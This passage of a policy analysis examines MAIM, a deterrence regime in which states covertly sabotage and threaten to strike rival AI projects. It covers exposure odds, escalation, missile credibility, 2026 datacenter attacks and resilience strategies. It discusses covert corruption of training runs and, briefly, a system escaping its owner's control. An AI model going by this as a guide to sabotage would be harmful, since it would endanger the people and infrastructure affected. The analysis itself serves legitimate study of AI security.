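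A claim of sabotage without proof is weak evidence, because a state that had done nothing could make it just as easily. If a bluffer and a real saboteur were equally likely to make the claim, the target should not change its estimate of the chance of sabotage. Delaney also notes that China has a history of "final warnings" that came to little. Still, even a small suspicion can deter a military from using a model if the potential loss is large enough. If a military would gain 50 from using a model and lose 1,000 if the model turned out to be compromised, a 5% chance of tampering would be enough reason not to use it. The claim could therefore keep a model out of military service without persuading its developer to stop research.

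Demonstrating the capability on a harmless target would be more convincing. A government might invite foreign officials to watch its specialists disable one of its own datacenters, built with the same kind of equipment as the rival's. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* examines how governments can gain from choosing what to reveal, using stealth aircraft and American missile-defense tests as examples. A demonstration would also give the specialists practice, and Holmes warns that a weapon nobody has practiced with may perform badly when needed.

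The observers might doubt that the same attack would work against their own laboratory, where defenders would be trying to stop it. They would also not learn whether the government would dare to use it. Others might copy what they saw. In *Correspondence*, a published exchange with Green and Long, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the risk that technology will spread. This risk is a serious concern for software that criminals could reuse.

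When a government publicly acknowledges an operation, it shows both ability and will, and the message reaches company executives as well as other governments. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) describes how the Trump administration publicized cyber operations against Iran and Russia, as well as plans for information warfare against senior Russian leaders. It calls such statements "tying-hands signals", meaning that a government can't easily back away from them without losing credibility at home and abroad.

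Publicly acknowledging sabotage makes the threat more believable, but it removes the main diplomatic advantage of acting covertly. The victim's government then has to answer to its public, and the attacker's government has to act if the rival ignores the threat. Acknowledging an operation could therefore commit the attacker to a confrontation it was trying to avoid.

Private notice avoids most of these problems. After a hidden operation, the attacking government could tell the other through a confidential channel that it was responsible, which activity it objected to, and what would end the sabotage. The message would reach officials even if the company had concealed the incident. As in Korea, both governments could then keep the matter from the public.

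The recipient would still want proof. The attacker could describe details that only the saboteur would know, but the company could use them to find and close the opening. The attacker might do better to predict a failure without explaining how it would happen. A correct prediction that had only a 1% chance of coming true by luck would be as informative as the signature in the earlier calculation, and it would give the engineers less help in finding the opening.

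Of these options, private notice is the best suited to changing a rival government's plans early, while both sides can still back down without embarrassment. But the attacker loses deniability with the government most likely to retaliate, and the notice helps only if that government can make the company stop.

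## How covert sabotage can turn into open conflict

A hidden sabotage campaign can become an open one in several ways, including exposure. A saboteur that keeps quiet to preserve its deniability can still lose it, for example if an insider defects with the details.

### Exposure

Suppose investigators have an independent 10% chance of tracing each operation to its author. The chance that seven operations all stay hidden is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so the chance of at least one exposure is about 52%. If the attacker took more care and halved the risk to 5% per operation, the chance of exposure would reach about 50% after 14 operations instead of seven.

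A state that relies on covert sabotage will probably need many operations. In the earlier comparison, erasing a six-month American lead took two of the most damaging attacks or twelve of the mildest. If each attack has a 10% chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one is exposed is 19% for two attacks and 72% for twelve.

These odds help explain Karl Mueller's point, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that attackers who expect to stay hidden are hard to deter by threats of retaliation. Suppose an attacker would gain 20 units from an operation and lose 100 if the victim retaliated. With a 10% chance of exposure, its expected loss is only 10, so the operation is still attractive. To deter it, the victim would have to threaten a loss of more than 200, and such a threat is hard to believe as a response to one corrupted training run. Each further operation carries the same 10%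 risk, so an attacker can judge each one sensibly and still end up exposed.

Mueller adds that attacks small or subtle enough to hide may also achieve less. If the mildest attacks carried a 2% risk each, twelve of them would carry a combined risk of 22%, slightly more than the 19% from the two damaging attacks at 10% each. An attacker that switches to smaller operations may therefore gain little safety, because it needs more of them.

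Real operations are rarely independent, since an agency tends to reuse its people, software and servers. In the extreme case, finding one operation would expose all seven. The chance of any exposure would then fall back to 10%, but a government that might overlook one corrupted training run would find it much harder to overlook seven.

Publicity also brings more people into the decision about how to respond. A finding that might have stayed with a few officials then involves legislators, who answer to voters. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 exercise, hosted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, in which members of Congress practiced weighing responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure.

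A victim can slow escalation by asking for an explanation before it retaliates. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents involving superintelligence. Erica Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals communicate and could lower the risk of accidental escalation. The agreement includes no verification or enforcement. A saboteur could lie over the channel, and a victim that later found proof of the lie would have less reason to believe what it heard in the next crisis.

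### Disappointing results

Failed sabotage can also lead to escalation, because each failure gives the attacker less reason to keep trying covertly. Suppose the attacker initially thinks the project is equally likely to be vulnerable, with each operation having a 60% chance of working, or well defended, with each having a 10% chance. The attacker should then give its first operation a 35% chance of working. After three failures, it should be 92% confident that the project is well defended and give a fourth operation only a 14% chance.

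By then the attacker has good reason to give up on covert sabotage, but instead of attacking openly it could bargain or stop trying to hold the leader back. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, planning to steal what they can and put the technology to better use. Preventive attacks would then undermine that plan.

A government that expects its rival's lead to become permanent has no such alternative. The states that are most afraid are therefore under the most pressure to escalate when sabotage fails, and they are also the states expected to carry out sabotage under MAIM.

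### Too little time for the lower rungs

A government that discovers a dangerous project late may not have time to try covert sabotage. According to notes on *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, a book by Erica and Shawn Lonergan, serious cyberattacks require time, access and technical conditions that are rarely all in place when leaders want to act. If a recursion moved quickly, a government could have missiles ready to launch but no way into the laboratory's network.

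Time pressure also changes the advice that leaders receive. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. The recommendations depended on how much time participants thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage favored a more aggressive response that would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

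Two advisers who read the same intelligence report could recommend different rungs of the escalation ladder because they disagreed about a definition. Bypassing the usual procedures would also exclude some of the people most likely to notice the disagreement.

Resilience could relieve some of this pressure, because leaders who expected their AI industry to survive an attack would have less reason to answer an ambiguous one within hours. Frelinger and Mueller base their resilience strategy on developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Resilience does less to relieve the pressure on the saboteur, who fears that the project will succeed.

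An attacker can also save time by preparing its access to a rival's systems in advance. The attacker is then less likely to need missiles at the last minute, but it must break in long before deciding whether to attack.

### Spying mistaken for preparation to attack

Arnold's worry that a victim may interpret spying as preparation for an attack also applies to the systems governments use to command their nuclear forces. Lindsay (2019) explains in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that adversaries have reason to penetrate those systems for intelligence in peacetime and to attack the forces themselves in wartime. At an AI company, an intruder who can read the training code may also be able to change it.

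MAIM could make this kind of misunderstanding more likely, because espionage is the lowest rung of its escalation ladder. A government that takes the ladder seriously may see a spy as the first step toward missile strikes, and may begin its own sabotage early to avoid falling behind.

Lonergan and Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* that the intelligence value of cyber operations can make leaders reluctant to use them for escalatory attacks. An attack may reveal the intrusion and end the flow of information. This restraint is strongest when there is still plenty to learn. If a rival were a week away from superintelligence, a government would gain little from another year of spying and might as well use its access to attack while it still could.

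### Spillover into civilian and military systems

Sabotage can do unintended damage. Delaney warns that a victim may see an attack on AI infrastructure as more escalatory than the attacker intended, because economic and military power depend so closely on that infrastructure.

Suppose a saboteur degrades a model to slow down a company's research, but the company has already supplied the same model to an air force, which uses it to plan supply flights. During a tense month, shipments start going to the wrong bases. The air force thinks an enemy is preparing to fight, when the saboteur was only trying to gain a few weeks in an AI race.

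Lonergan and Lonergan generally expect cyber operations not to escalate, but they make an exception for cases like this. They find that, because conventional and nuclear weapons depend on digital systems, cyber operations could lead to unintended escalation under a narrow set of conditions. They are particularly concerned about threats to nuclear command and control.

A conflict over something else can also spread to AI projects. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions, whatever it thought about superintelligence. Delaney adds that once fighting over Taiwan had begun, further attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish. Sabotage planned in a calm period to delay a training run could take effect during a crisis, and the victim might mistake it for the start of the war.

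Developers could reduce the danger of escalation by keeping experimental models and their datacenters separate from anything the armed forces use, but they would lose some of their best customers. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement makes a corrupted system less likely to start a nuclear war by itself, but the humans in control could still misread what they saw.

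### Several saboteurs at once

Under MAIM, a state can expect sabotage if even one rival considers its project too dangerous. Several rivals may therefore sabotage the leading project, each knowing little about the others.

Suppose three states each carry out two operations, and the victim has a 10% chance of tracing each operation. Each state faces a 19% risk that at least one of its own operations is traced, but the chance that the victim traces at least one of the six is 47%. No single state controls the total damage either. If each wants to delay the project by 15 days, together they may delay it by 45, and the victim may conclude that one determined enemy is trying to stop it altogether.

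The victim may then retaliate against the only state it has caught, even though others caused most of the damage. It may also blame a state that did nothing. In another exercise in the same series, RAND asked participants to play senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response.

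Rivals differ in their ability to carry out covert sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* points out that some states may be unable to sabotage a well-defended project by hacking, and may see few ways to protect themselves short of force. The state least capable of covert sabotage could then be the first to attack openly, even if more capable states still had covert options and wanted to use them.

The channel agreed in September 2026 would help less here, because it connects only Washington and Beijing. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which would let several states shut down a project together. The states would then decide jointly instead of each deciding in secret, but the project's owner would first have to accept the switch.

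### The chance to negotiate on the way up

None of these routes leads automatically to war. Mueller writes that there is strong historical evidence against the idea that wars start by accident. Leaders have to decide to fight, so even after an exposure or a misunderstanding, a leader can still refuse to escalate.

Delaney's case for gradual steps, which reveal red lines and leave time to negotiate, is most useful here. He gives reasons to think both sides would want a settlement. Americans do not see dominance over China as a key priority and very much want to avoid a nuclear war, and most US objectives are compatible with China remaining a major power. A Chinese government frightened enough to sabotage American AI would probably also accept limits on its own AI.

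The argument that sabotage can lead to negotiations is strongest if the saboteur has stopped racing. Delaney expects that the Americans would probably escalate if China attacked their projects while expanding its own. Corrupting a training run could look like rough arms control if the state responsible had paused its own work, but it could look like cheating if that state was still competing. A state that wants its sabotage to lead to negotiations therefore needs to show restraint at home, which is difficult while it denies any part in the sabotage.

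Domestic politics could also block the settlement. Delaney acknowledges that American leaders might see giving in as weak, and that hawks could win the argument. He suggests that these leaders could avoid appearing to surrender by attributing the slowdown to their own safety concerns. Keeping the attack secret from the public also makes it easier for a president to change course.

### Research on cyber conflict

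Studies of past cyber operations give Delaney considerable support. One question in this research is whether people respond to an attack's effects or to the means used. In a 2019 study that Hoover Institution slides (2020) list among the experimental evidence, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed Americans about hypothetical attacks on the United States. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with similar effects.

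If leaders think the same way, they have a natural stopping point between hacking and bombing. This complicates Barnett and Scher's advice to avoid large jumps in severity, because fear of a large jump can discourage leaders from escalating. Filling the gap with arson or assassination might make escalation more gradual but also easier.

In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness use a dataset of cyber incidents between rival states. According to a review in Comment Central, they conclude that most activity in cyberspace consists of limited operations that states use to gather information, apply pressure and manage the risk of escalation. In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, a US think tank that favors limited government, Valeriano and Jensen count 272 major operations from 2000 to 2016, of which 148 were espionage, 89 disrupted a target's systems and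 35 degraded them. The paper describes many covert operations as attempts to manage escalation and deter later attacks.

That record contains much more spying than sabotage. Sabotaging an AI project would usually resemble the 35 degradation operations, which make up 13% of the total. Even if none of those 35 had led to war, the true risk of war could still be several percent per operation, which adds up to a serious risk over a campaign that needs a dozen.

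Simulations and surveys let researchers study crises that are rare in the historical record. In *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) examined how people respond to an international crisis when they can choose among diplomatic, economic, military and cyber options. They found that cyber operations did not create an incentive to use military force, and called them a valuable "offramp", a way to respond without escalating.

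Lonergan and Lonergan's explanation is that secrecy and deniability give both governments some room to respond calmly. On this view, the ambiguity that makes covert sabotage a poor warning also makes it easier for the victim to let the matter drop.

### Whether that restraint would survive higher stakes

The evidence comes mostly from disputes in which neither side expected to lose everything. An essay from the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* warns policymakers against counting on cyber operations to calm a crisis, partly because nobody has used them in a militarized crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. Valeriano, Jensen and Maness's work examines long-standing rivalries, and a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses urges policymakers who want to use it for decisions during a crisis to consider what it was designed to investigate.

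In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast on cyber and nuclear risks, a contributor explains that there is plenty of data about cyber operations but very little about how they interact with nuclear weapons. The contributor proposes learning from the existing data and criticizes comparisons with Pearl Harbor for drawing attention to scenarios that may never happen.

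Another article in the journal, *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), argues that the effect of cyber operations depends on the political situation. In calm periods they can reduce tension because states use them in place of something worse, but in an acute crisis they can make escalation more likely. If so, the covert steps in MAIM would become more dangerous as a breakthrough approached.

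Higher stakes would also reduce how certain an attacker needs to be before launching a missile strike. In the earlier example, an attacker that stood to lose 150 units from the project's success would have to be 67% sure that the project was dangerous, but one that stood to lose 1,000 would need to be only 10% sure. Leaders could therefore show much less restraint when the stakes are higher, even if their temperament hasn't changed.

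Escalation depends on how large the leaders believe the loss would be. Import AI, discussing a RAND paper on preventive attack, concludes that the race for advanced AI makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. MAIM needs governments to take superintelligence seriously, but persuading them to do so could therefore weaken the restraint that researchers have observed. Other reasons for caution would remain, including the fear of nuclear war. The research gives good reason to expect that a first covert operation would not start a war, but much less reason to expect the same of the last operation before a feared breakthrough.

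### Evidence from games

Tabletop exercises can at least place players in such a race. According to MIRI's critique of MAIM, Abecassis saw the United States and China slow each other down in games of *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. He calls the result a stable dynamic. Even kinetic strikes did not stop AI development in any of the games he saw, though he admits that the sample is limited.

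His observation supports both sides of the argument. Players sabotaged one another without starting an uncontrolled war, as Delaney would hope. But they also failed to halt the race, and that failure could lead a real government to escalate. The result may reflect the rules as much as the players, because whoever runs the game decides how much damage each attack does.

A mathematical model produces a similar pattern. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. The American and Chinese economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but the countries end up sabotaging each other. Powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes each make the competition less stable when added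 to the model. Mutual sabotage may therefore be stable only while neither side thinks it could gain by striking first.

In the game *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that government teams that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time.

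Such games are more useful for learning how people reason than for estimating how often war would break out. An article in War on the Rocks argues that when people play a game only once or twice, much of its value comes from learning how and why they made their decisions. Another article there notes that repeating a game with different people can average out some of their quirks, but never all. Players also know that nobody will die if they choose badly, which could make them bolder or more casual than real leaders.

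*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), a larger study, tested how cyber capabilities affect decisions in a nuclear crisis. It used a wargame with 580 players and varied what teams knew about cyber weaknesses in their own nuclear command systems and about their ability to exploit the enemy's. Players who feared that their systems were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from players who were overconfident in their ability to hack the enemy, because they favored more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces.

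Under MAIM, the saboteur may need watching at least as closely as the victim, because a government that has spent months inside a rival's networks without being caught may come to believe it can control what happens next.

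## Whether the threat of open attack is believable

A government that finds a rival has hacked its laboratories will take the intrusion more seriously if it expects missiles to follow. The open steps on the escalation ladder can therefore influence a race even if nobody takes them. This requires the rival to make what MIRI calls a credible commitment to impose a cost.

Suppose a racing state values success at 100 and restraint at 0, and would lose 10 if covert sabotage stopped its project. If sabotage works 40% of the time and nothing follows a failure, racing is worth (0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 10) = 56, so the state races. Now suppose the rival might bomb the state's datacenters after a failed operation, leaving the state with a loss of 200 instead of a gain of 100. Racing stops being worthwhile if the state puts the chance of bombing after a failure above about 31%, so the threat can deter the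 state even if it thinks the rival is probably bluffing. But if the state puts the chance at 5%, racing is still worth 47, and the covert warning changes little.

### How many sites an attacker would have to hit

Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend above-ground datacenters against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight. Burying the datacenters would be slow and expensive. Mazarr still finds the threat unconvincing, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

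Both claims can be true, since one concerns a single building and the other a whole industry. Suppose each missile has an independent 80% chance of disabling a datacenter. An attacker that fires three missiles at each of ten sites needs 30 missiles and has about a 92% chance of disabling all ten. Against 250 sites, it would need 750 missiles and would have only a 13% chance of disabling them all.

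It therefore matters how much of a country's frontier computing sits in its largest datacenters. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described American datacenters as reaching gigawatt scale, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. China's computing may be more scattered. A report described by a George Washington University news site counted more than 250 AI datacenters built or announced by China by mid-2024, across every region. Some of those may never have opened, and many are probably too small to matter to a frontier project.

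Suppose a country's ten largest sites hold 60% of its AI computing power. A raid that destroyed them would leave 40%. If progress depended on computing power alone, a project with one year to go would then need two and a half years. Those 30 missiles would delay it by 18 months, far longer than one corrupted training run would. Mazarr's objection is persuasive if the attacker wants to stop a rival's AI industry, but less so if it only wants to slow one project.

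An intelligence recursion would be harder to interrupt than a single training run. Training a large model works best on closely connected chips, but copies of a finished model can do research from many separate sites. Strikes could still slow the recursion, because it would need large clusters to train each successor, but the copies could keep working in the meantime.

An attacker could also aim at the factories that supply the chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chain for the best AI hardware is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. The attacker would have far fewer targets to hit, but the rival would keep the chips it already had. Many of the most important factories are also in other countries, which would have their own reasons to retaliate if attacked.

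China has a particular problem in threatening a limited strike on American soil. Delaney notes that if China fired its long-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, the United States does not seem to have a way to know that the strike was non-nuclear. American commanders would have to decide how to respond before the warheads landed. Delaney thinks this might make Beijing especially reluctant to use these missiles.

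A nuclear weapon detonated at high altitude is the only weapon on his list that could disable hundreds of sites at once. He thinks a few of these could set American AI back by years, and that the United States probably couldn't intercept all the missiles carrying them. This supports Mazarr's point about nuclear weapons. An attacker can destroy a few datacenters with conventional missiles or threaten the entire industry with nuclear ones, but a rival has much less reason to believe the nuclear threat.

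The threat may also stop being believable if the attacker waits too long. Mazarr argues that if one side reaches superintelligence before it is attacked, it could then prevent the other from attacking at all. An attacker that waits for conclusive evidence may no longer have a working missile force to threaten with.

### Datacenters under attack in 2026

Governments have already attacked datacenters in a war. In early March 2026, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near an Amazon datacenter in Bahrain (Kelvin Chan, *Iran's revenge*, Associated Press, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire suppression caused further damage. The sites had guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, but these were no use against drones.

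Amazon designs its network so that neighboring datacenters can take over from one that fails. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the attacks took out two of the three groups of datacenters in the UAE region at once, so the standard backup plans failed and there were massive outages. Chan described the disruption as localized and limited compared with software failures that had caused outages worldwide. The two accounts are compatible, because customers outside the region could carry on while services inside it failed.

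Repairs take a long time, and an attacker can extend the delay by hitting a site again during repairs. Amazon expected to need months to bring its Gulf facilities back to full operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. Iran then hit the Bahrain site again on July 21, Egypt Independent reports.

Israel and the United States also struck two datacenters in Tehran early in the war, one of them linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Noon Post. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* reports that Iran later named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets" and singled out Stargate UAE, a large AI datacenter project.

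These attacks are strong evidence that datacenters are vulnerable, even to weapons much cheaper than hypersonic missiles. They are weaker evidence that China or the United States would bomb the other's laboratories, because Iran was already at war, has no nuclear weapons, and hit commercial facilities in neighboring countries. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) says the attacks did not change the Gulf states' plans, though he thinks Iran wanted to create hesitation about building AI infrastructure in the UAE. If he is right, developers may not stop even after a state has carried out its threat.

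### Retaliation against a maiming attack

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the threats behind MAIM may not be credible, because the victim can deter a maiming attack by threatening to retaliate. They cite the first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The review's phrase was "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", a category that included attacks on civilian infrastructure. The Biden administration's 2022 review also kept nuclear weapons as a deterrent to a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. Neither review specified how the United States would respond to an attack on an AI datacenter.

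Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation means that an attacker has to be much surer the project is dangerous before a strike is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a missile strike was certain to work and meant a loss of 100 units for the attacker. It was worthwhile once the attacker was 10% sure that the project was dangerous, because a dangerous project threatened a loss of 1,000. If the strike also carries a 5% chance of nuclear war, at a loss of 10,000, its expected loss rises to 600, and the attacker has to be 60% sure. If the chance of nuclear war is above 9%, the strike isn't worthwhile even for an attacker that is certain of the danger.

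The victim's threat to retaliate has to be believable too. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller writes that there is certainly some threshold below which subtle, limited or ambiguous attacks would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, though nobody can be sure in advance where it is. Few people would expect a president to risk American cities over a corrupted training run, but the threat would be more believable if the attack were a raid on datacenters across the country.

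The threat of nuclear retaliation is therefore most believable against open attacks, yet covert sabotage is supposed to work as a warning because open attacks could follow it. A state may be able to sabotage a rival's training run with little risk and still not convince the rival that it would dare to do anything worse.

The same problem affects the power grid example that Hendrycks and Khoja use to defend MAIM. If the threat of a nuclear response has kept rivals from attacking the American grid, that threat could also deter China from attacking the power plants that supply datacenters. Attacking those plants is one of the ladder's main alternatives to missiles.

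American planning for its own strikes still seemed to be at an early stage in late 2026. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), an August report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, recommends a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might act against a Chinese AGI project. It also raises the possibility of strikes on Chinese datacenters, and notes that agencies would have to work out which facilities to hit and with which weapons. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, reports that the idea was widely criticized as reckless. Public discussion makes the option more familiar to Beijing, but the United States has not made a credible commitment to strike if it still needs to choose its targets.

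### Trading a rook for a queen

The victim of a maiming attack could retaliate by damaging the attacker's AI industry. This seems proportionate, but it may not deter a state that is losing the race. Mueller, drawing on his earlier commentary with Rehman and Mazarr, compares such a state to a chess player who would gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen.

Suppose the leader's AI industry is worth 100 and the follower's is worth 40. The follower destroys half of the leader's industry, and the leader destroys half of the follower's in return. The follower loses 20 and the leader loses 50, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 to 30. A follower that cares mainly about the gap will welcome the exchange.

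If threatening a follower's AI projects would not deter it from attacking a datacenter, the leader has to threaten something the follower values more, such as its ports or armed forces. But the follower may doubt that the leader would widen the conflict over a datacenter. Mueller notes that retaliation outside the AI sector can be less credible for this reason. States with very little AI of their own are the hardest to deter by threatening their AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country such as Russia might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

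### When preventive attack becomes likely

A state considering preventive war compares fighting now with the position it expects to be in later. War is more tempting if its leaders expect a large, rapid and lasting shift in power and think that force can prevent it, and less tempting as the expected losses from war rise. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) develops a framework of such variables and applies it to three AGI scenarios. It concludes that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks more generally.

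MAIM relies on the follower's threat to attack the leader. But the follower would have to attack a strong rival over a danger it can't yet measure. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, and may have better weapons for stopping others from building it. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the threat of open attack is more believable from a state that already has a monopoly on AGI, which would use the threat to protect the monopoly that MAIM aims to prevent.

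The threat can work even if war is unlikely, because the racing state in the opening example would stop at a 31% chance of being bombed after a failed sabotage operation. But since war is unlikely, leaders would probably need strong evidence before they put the chance that high. Desperate governments sometimes attack against the odds, as Mueller says Japan did in 1941. He thinks Chinese leaders could plausibly feel the same desperation if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI.

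### What Delaney's 25% measures

Delaney reached his 25% by multiplying three estimates: a 70% chance that China expects near-total disempowerment, a 60% chance that it then delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. He uses "disempowerment" to mean that the Communist Party would fall or China would no longer be a great power.

The first two figures imply a 42% chance that China carries out attacks serious enough to cause the delay. The United States then backs down in about 25% of all cases and doesn't in about 17%. The cases where it doesn't back down deserve as much attention as those where it does, because they leave two nuclear powers in a confrontation after one has done the other serious damage.

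Cyberattacks alone could cause a six-month delay, so none of these figures is the chance of a missile strike. Delaney notes that states already treat cyberattacks as fairly normal, while strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behavior. His 60% estimate for Chinese attacks may therefore depend mostly on cyberattacks and other milder forms of sabotage.

The calculation also omits the outcome in which deterrence works best, where American leaders avoid racing because they fear sabotage. China would then have no need to attack, and Delaney's second condition would not be met. He recognizes this possibility but doesn't give it a separate probability, so the chance that MAIM holds back American AI in some way could be higher than 25%.

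The product is sensitive to small changes in Delaney's estimates. It would be 39% if each estimate were ten percentage points higher, and 15% if each were ten points lower. Even the higher figure would not mean that a MAIM regime could last for years. Delaney thinks its durability depends on verification, because a state that can't check whether its rival is complying has reason to break out first.

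### Protect, threaten or reassure

Mueller describes three approaches for a state that wants to avoid being attacked: "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward". Each affects a different part of the ladder.

Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed. A developer can harden its software against hackers, disperse its datacenters, or keep enough spare capacity to recover quickly. The main drawback is that the developer pays most of the cost in advance, whether or not anyone attacks. It also has to defend many points, and an attacker can choose any that are left exposed. Mueller adds that a low chance of success deters only if the attempt is expensive. A covert operation that costs very little may be worth trying even if it will probably fail, so protection could discourage missile strikes while hackers keep trying.

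The approach also has an offensive side, in which a state destroys a rival's means of attack before the rival uses them or even finishes developing them. This would add another preventive attack to a dispute that is already about such attacks, and Mueller warns that it could trigger a major war between the United States and China.

Threats of punishment can look cheaper, because the United States already pays for armed forces built to deter China. A government can make limited threats more believable by committing itself publicly, or by placing likely targets near civilians so that an attack seems more likely to escalate. Placing targets near civilians is the opposite of the remote siting that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

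Reassuring a rival gives it less reason to attack. Governments could do this by sharing technology, opening their projects to outside scrutiny, or deliberately leaving their AI infrastructure vulnerable. Mueller doubts that the last option would be easy for the United States, because its AI industry is large, has many backups and belongs mostly to private companies. A promise of restraint reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could punish a breach.

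A state can't fully protect its datacenters and also leave them vulnerable to reassure its rivals. Some measures avoid this conflict, such as getting better at identifying who carried out a hidden attack, which Mueller considers clearly desirable. This would matter most for covert sabotage, where threats of punishment are weakest. A state that could reliably identify a saboteur would make the first steps of the escalation ladder riskier for its rivals without acquiring any new means of attacking them.

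### Mutual restraint and resilience

Mazarr would remove the threat of preventive attack from official policy. Under his strategy, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. The strategy also includes better intelligence on AI programs, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and broad preparation for attacks and accidents involving AI.

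He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Striking first was pointless then because each side could survive the attack and retaliate, and this kept the nuclear peace, whereas MAIM depends on each side remaining vulnerable to a first strike. He wants governments to hide, disperse and harden their AI systems so that no attacker could expect to get away with destroying them.

A promise not to attack would deter open attack better than covert sabotage, because everyone would notice a missile strike, but a government that corrupted a training run might never be found out. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that neither side ever faces a sudden and comprehensive defeat. He concedes that leaders who came to expect such a defeat might be tempted to attack.

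Frelinger and Mueller also emphasize survival in their 2026 strategy, AGI Rideout. They want the United States to build a more resilient AI industry and develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI could give its adversaries. Their priorities are to avoid disaster however the AI race turns out and to leave American leaders as many options as possible in a world with advanced AI. They don't aim to win the race or slow it down.

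If the strategy worked, a rival would gain less from attacking American projects and the United States would have less need to attack a rival's, so both would have less reason to use the ladder. But resilience against a hostile state protects less against a system that escapes its owner's control. A government that feared a runaway AI more than a foreign army would still want a way to stop the project, and resilience would make that harder.

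### Whether hardening invites panic

Hendrycks and Khoja object to heavy protection for a related reason. They warn that an opaque, heavily hardened race for superintelligence would "invite panic and uncontrolled escalation", and advise states not to harden their projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. In their view, rivals stay calmer if they can see a project and know they could still disable it.

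Mueller assesses many of the same measures the opposite way. He observes that most ways of protecting an AI industry provide little offensive power, so they shouldn't make a rival feel much less secure. That is a good argument if the rival fears an attack by existing weapons, but if it fears the AI project itself, even purely defensive measures are threatening because they protect the project.

Burying a datacenter could also take years, and a rival watching the construction would know that it could destroy the project now but perhaps not later. The rival might then attack before it was sure of the danger, because it could lose the option while waiting for better evidence. Spare power equipment and backup copies at other sites are less provocative because a developer can have them in place within months, and because they speed up its recovery from an attack without putting the project permanently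 out of a rival's reach.

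## Three past sabotage campaigns: Norway, Iran and North Korea

Governments sabotaged rival weapons programs long before anyone proposed doing the same to AI projects. The Allies attacked Germany's supply of heavy water in occupied Norway. The United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program, and the United States reportedly tried to make North Korean missiles fail. All three campaigns relied on covert steps before any bombing, so they provide evidence about what such steps delay, how much the target understands, whether it changes course, and whether open force follows.

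### Heavy water in Norway

German physicists wanted heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, to control the reaction in a nuclear reactor. They thought they needed about five tonnes. The only large source was Vemork, a plant in southern Norway owned by the company Norsk Hydro. Germany took control of the plant in 1940, and by late 1942 it was making roughly 100 kg a month.

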